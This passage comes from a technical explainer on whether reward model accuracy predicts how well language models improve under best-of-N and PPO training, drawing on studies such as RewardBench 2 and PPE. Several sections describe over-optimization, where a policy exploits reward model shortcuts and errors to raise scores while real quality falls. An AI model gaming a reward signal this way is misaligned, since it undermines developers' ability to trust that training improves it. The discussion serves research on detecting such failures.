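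Suppose an answer scores 2.0, and rewriting it to include a list adds 0.3 for the list and 0.5 for polish. The rewrite scores 2.8, so comparing it with the original overstates the effect of the list as 0.8. A second rewrite that removes the list but keeps the polish scores 2.5, and the difference between the two rewrites is the list's true effect of 0.3. This works only if both rewrites carry the same unintended changes. If the second adds another 0.2 of polish, the estimate falls to 0.1.

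Removing a feature also seems to be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the quality of direct rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. A more guided editing method narrowed the gap, with ratings of 9.60 and 9.32. Because the rater is also a language model, it may miss some of the same unintended changes.

Editing answers with fixed rules avoids a language model's habits, but it can remove useful content. *DynaCF* discards an edited answer if it shares too few words with the original, and requires edits to mathematics and code to keep every number. An edit that deletes a "not" could still pass these checks. Srivastava and colleagues raise a similar concern, that paraphrasing can change an answer's substance as well as its wording. If a paraphrase accidentally corrects the rejected answer, a reward model is right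 to change its preference.

Before testing the model, a developer can check the edits by asking people to compare each edited answer with the original without knowing which is which. For a surface edit, they should find the two equally good. If they prefer the original 70% of the time, a reward model that scores the edited version lower may be responding to a real loss of quality. The developer can also have the language model that made the edits rewrite some answers without changing either the shortcut or the quality. The average change in margin from these neutral rewrites measures the effect of rewriting alone, and a surface edit is evidence of a shortcut only if its effect is clearly larger.

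## How well accuracy predicts behaviour after training

Editing a pair can show what a reward model rewards, but developers build reward models to improve language models. During training, the reward model scores answers the language model has just written, which may look quite unlike those in any test set. The reward model's accuracy matters to developers mainly as a predictor of how good the language model will become.

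### Picking answers and training on scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model (called the policy) writes answers, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

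Both methods favour the highest-scoring answers, so a rare error can do far more damage than its small effect on accuracy suggests. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary answers perfectly but gives its highest scores to a type of bad answer that makes up 1% of the policy's output. It would rank about 98% of random pairs correctly. But choosing the highest-scoring answer would yield a bad one 15% of the time with 16 candidates and 47% of the time with 64. Reinforcement learning could be worse, because each update makes the bad answers more common. This is over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

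### Ten reward models with known errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how a reward model's errors affect the policy. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, each with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Because nobody has a formula for what people really want, they used one model as the "golden" reward, representing true preferences, and treated the other nine as imperfect versions of it. They repeated this with each model as the golden reward, which produced 90 combinations.

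They then optimised Llama 3 8B with each reward model and divided the resulting gain in golden reward by the gain from optimising the golden reward directly. The correlation between this ratio and accuracy on RewardBench's answers was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if the imperfect reward were the golden reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Accuracy a would then determine d, the share of any gain in the imperfect reward that is real. They solve the relation numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

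d = sin²(π(a − ½))

Half of the gain is real at 75% accuracy, about 90% at 90% accuracy and only 10% at 60% accuracy.

The best-of-N results included clear outliers from this curve. Stronger optimisation hardly ever lowered the golden reward when the golden model had no flipped labels, but when 15% of its labels were flipped, the golden reward fell noticeably for nearly all the other models, including some with similar accuracy. The errors evidently weren't just independent noise. Errors from a shortcut aren't independent either, because a model that rewards bold text does so every time, and a policy can exploit that. This experiment probably understates the danger, since all ten reward models learned from the same answers and may share the same shortcuts.

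How well accuracy predicted the outcome depended more on the quality of the answers being compared than on whether they came from the policy itself, which didn't consistently help. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one, while for best-of-N they compared a middling answer with a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further toward high-reward answers, so the reward model has to be reliable among those.

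### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, reports human judgements of language models trained using nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. The answer it scored highest became the chosen answer, and an answer of random rank became the rejected one. Training with DPO on each reward model's pairs produced nine versions of the language model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared these and a few models without this training, not knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

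The best version, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on the Arena's scale, compared with 1178 for the starting model. That gap corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine versions scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The version trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

Of the measures based on human preferences, accuracy on individual votes predicted these results best. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues focused on accuracy in the subjects where each reward model was weakest, perhaps because training can exploit any weak area. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with these results. This may be because learning which chatbots people like helps a reward model rank them, but doesn't help it choose among 16 answers from the same chatbot.

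RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, but this result needs caution because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that all did well on RewardBench, which left little variation in the scores. The sample was also small. With nine models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.96, and because they tried many measures, the best one probably looks better than it is. The benchmark's votes and the final votes also came from the same website, so a taste for formatting could have influenced both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final votes for style, the correlations with human-preference measures fell slightly, while those with tests of correctness didn't change.

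### When a top-scoring reward model fails

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The models' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. The models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than it was with nine strong ones.

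Results with PPO were less predictable. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. The benchmark could identify poor reward models but not distinguish decent ones from good ones.

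Some high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Their developers had built them from a different starting model than the policy. For example, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also suffered when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Changing the penalty for drifting from the policy's starting model didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the reward model itself.

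### Why perfect accuracy can mean slow learning

Accuracy counts only whether a margin is positive, but reinforcement learning also depends on its size. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which for a given prompt equals

½ × average of [r(y) − r(y′)]²

where y and y′ are two answers drawn from the policy. This is half the average squared margin between the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

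Suppose a policy is equally likely to give a good, a middling or a bad answer. Reward model A scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it ranks every pair correctly. Reward model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly. In the simplest setting, the push toward an answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. The push toward the good answer is 0.0033 with A and 0.167 with B, which is 50 times as large.

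Multiplying A's scores by 50 would fix this, which is why researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling is not enough if a reward model's scores vary widely across answers the policy rarely writes but are nearly equal for answers the policy often writes. Training on trivially separable pairs could plausibly produce such a model. A reward model that has learned only to tell GPT-4 Turbo's style from Alpaca's may have wide margins on held-out pairs and still score all of a third model's answers about the same.

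In a related test, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, varying how many of the training answers came from the policy. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
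|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. At first, even the ordinary true reward did worse than one of the trained models. Relying on held-out pairs is risky because accuracy on them may not carry over to the policy's answers. The model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was 76.2% accurate on answers from that source but 58.7% accurate on the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

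After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the comparison included the squeezed reward, which was designed to be accurate but slow. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. High variance alone isn't enough. In a test of public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and its own scores rose the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

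Variance doesn't matter in the same way for best-of-N. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer, however narrow the margin.

### Errors that do little harm

Some reward model mistakes barely affect reinforcement learning. If the model ranks a bad answer above a slightly better one but scores both below the policy's average, training will usually make both less likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a harm-aware accuracy that ignores such mistakes.

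They also prove that some reward model errors help. A policy that often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones can get stuck on the mediocre ones, because they are frequent and score above average. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answers low scores can lead the policy to the excellent ones sooner.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The researchers measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the weak correlation.

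### The right label for the wrong reason

Some reward models write an explanation before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B (unrelated to the RRM training method described earlier). Their accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer3. Yet a Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, while its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

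The explanations differed more than the labels did. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each explanation with a reference. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's explanations for its correct choices failed this check 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

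Training a judge only to choose the right label can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training that also required a sound reason gave 76.3% accuracy and lowered that share to 29.2%. The policy trained with this second judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the label-only judge.

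Lai and colleagues report that label accuracy correlated with the policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of choices with both the right label and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Across the other six judges, the published HelpSteer3 scores give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Accuracy therefore predicted results fairly well for most of the judges but did not identify the one that failed badly. The stricter measure also has weaknesses, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote many of the reference reasons and checked the explanations, and a judge's stated reason may not be what determined its choice.

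### Comparing scores across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring answers from a large pool. This requires comparing answers to different prompts, which preference accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose the answers to one prompt should score 4 and 3, and the answers to another should score 2 and 1. A reward model that adds 4 to both scores for the second prompt still has 100% preference accuracy, but a developer who keeps the top two answers gets the two worst.

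In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on human ratings with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without this term had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% compared with 75.3%). But the 30% of answers it scored highest had an average rating 0.118 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the 30% the other model scored highest.

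Subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt from the scores of six public reward models changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. A preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on answers selected with and without the subtraction, so the benefit to a trained model remains unproven. The problem doesn't affect best-of-N or DPO, which compare answers to the same prompt, or reinforcement learning methods that subtract each prompt's average score.

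### Which pairs make accuracy informative

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of easy and hard pairs, calculating correlations separately for each section of RewardBench. Many pairs in the Chat section set a strong model against a weak one, while Chat Hard uses more closely matched answers. For best-of-N on the Chat prompts, accuracy on Chat Hard correlated with the outcome at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for accuracy on Chat. For PPO, the figures were 0.50 and 0.35. Chat Hard was also the better predictor for the other four types of prompt, with both methods.

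Part of the explanation is statistical. When most reward models score around 97% on 358 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so small differences between models are mostly noise. Shortcuts further weaken accuracy as a predictor, because the policy's own answers may not differ in the features that separated the test pairs.

Well-matched pairs reduce both problems. In PPE's tests of correctness, the same model wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just rewards length, averaged 46% on these pairs, and the best reward model averaged 69%. Average accuracy on these pairs predicted the Arena votes well. Ma and colleagues also report that Personalized RewardBench predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes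 that benchmark's paired answers as similar in overall quality. Close matching may not be the only reason the benchmark predicts well, because a test of personal preferences should have an advantage in predicting how well a model serves them.

Accuracy isn't a sufficient test even on hard pairs. RewardBench 2 is much harder than its predecessor, yet some of its top scorers failed with PPO, and RRM-32B scored slightly higher on it than Qwen3-14B. Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score a prerequisite for reinforcement learning but not a guarantee of success. The evidence against easy pairs is also incomplete, because none of these studies varied only the strength of the shortcuts in the test pairs.
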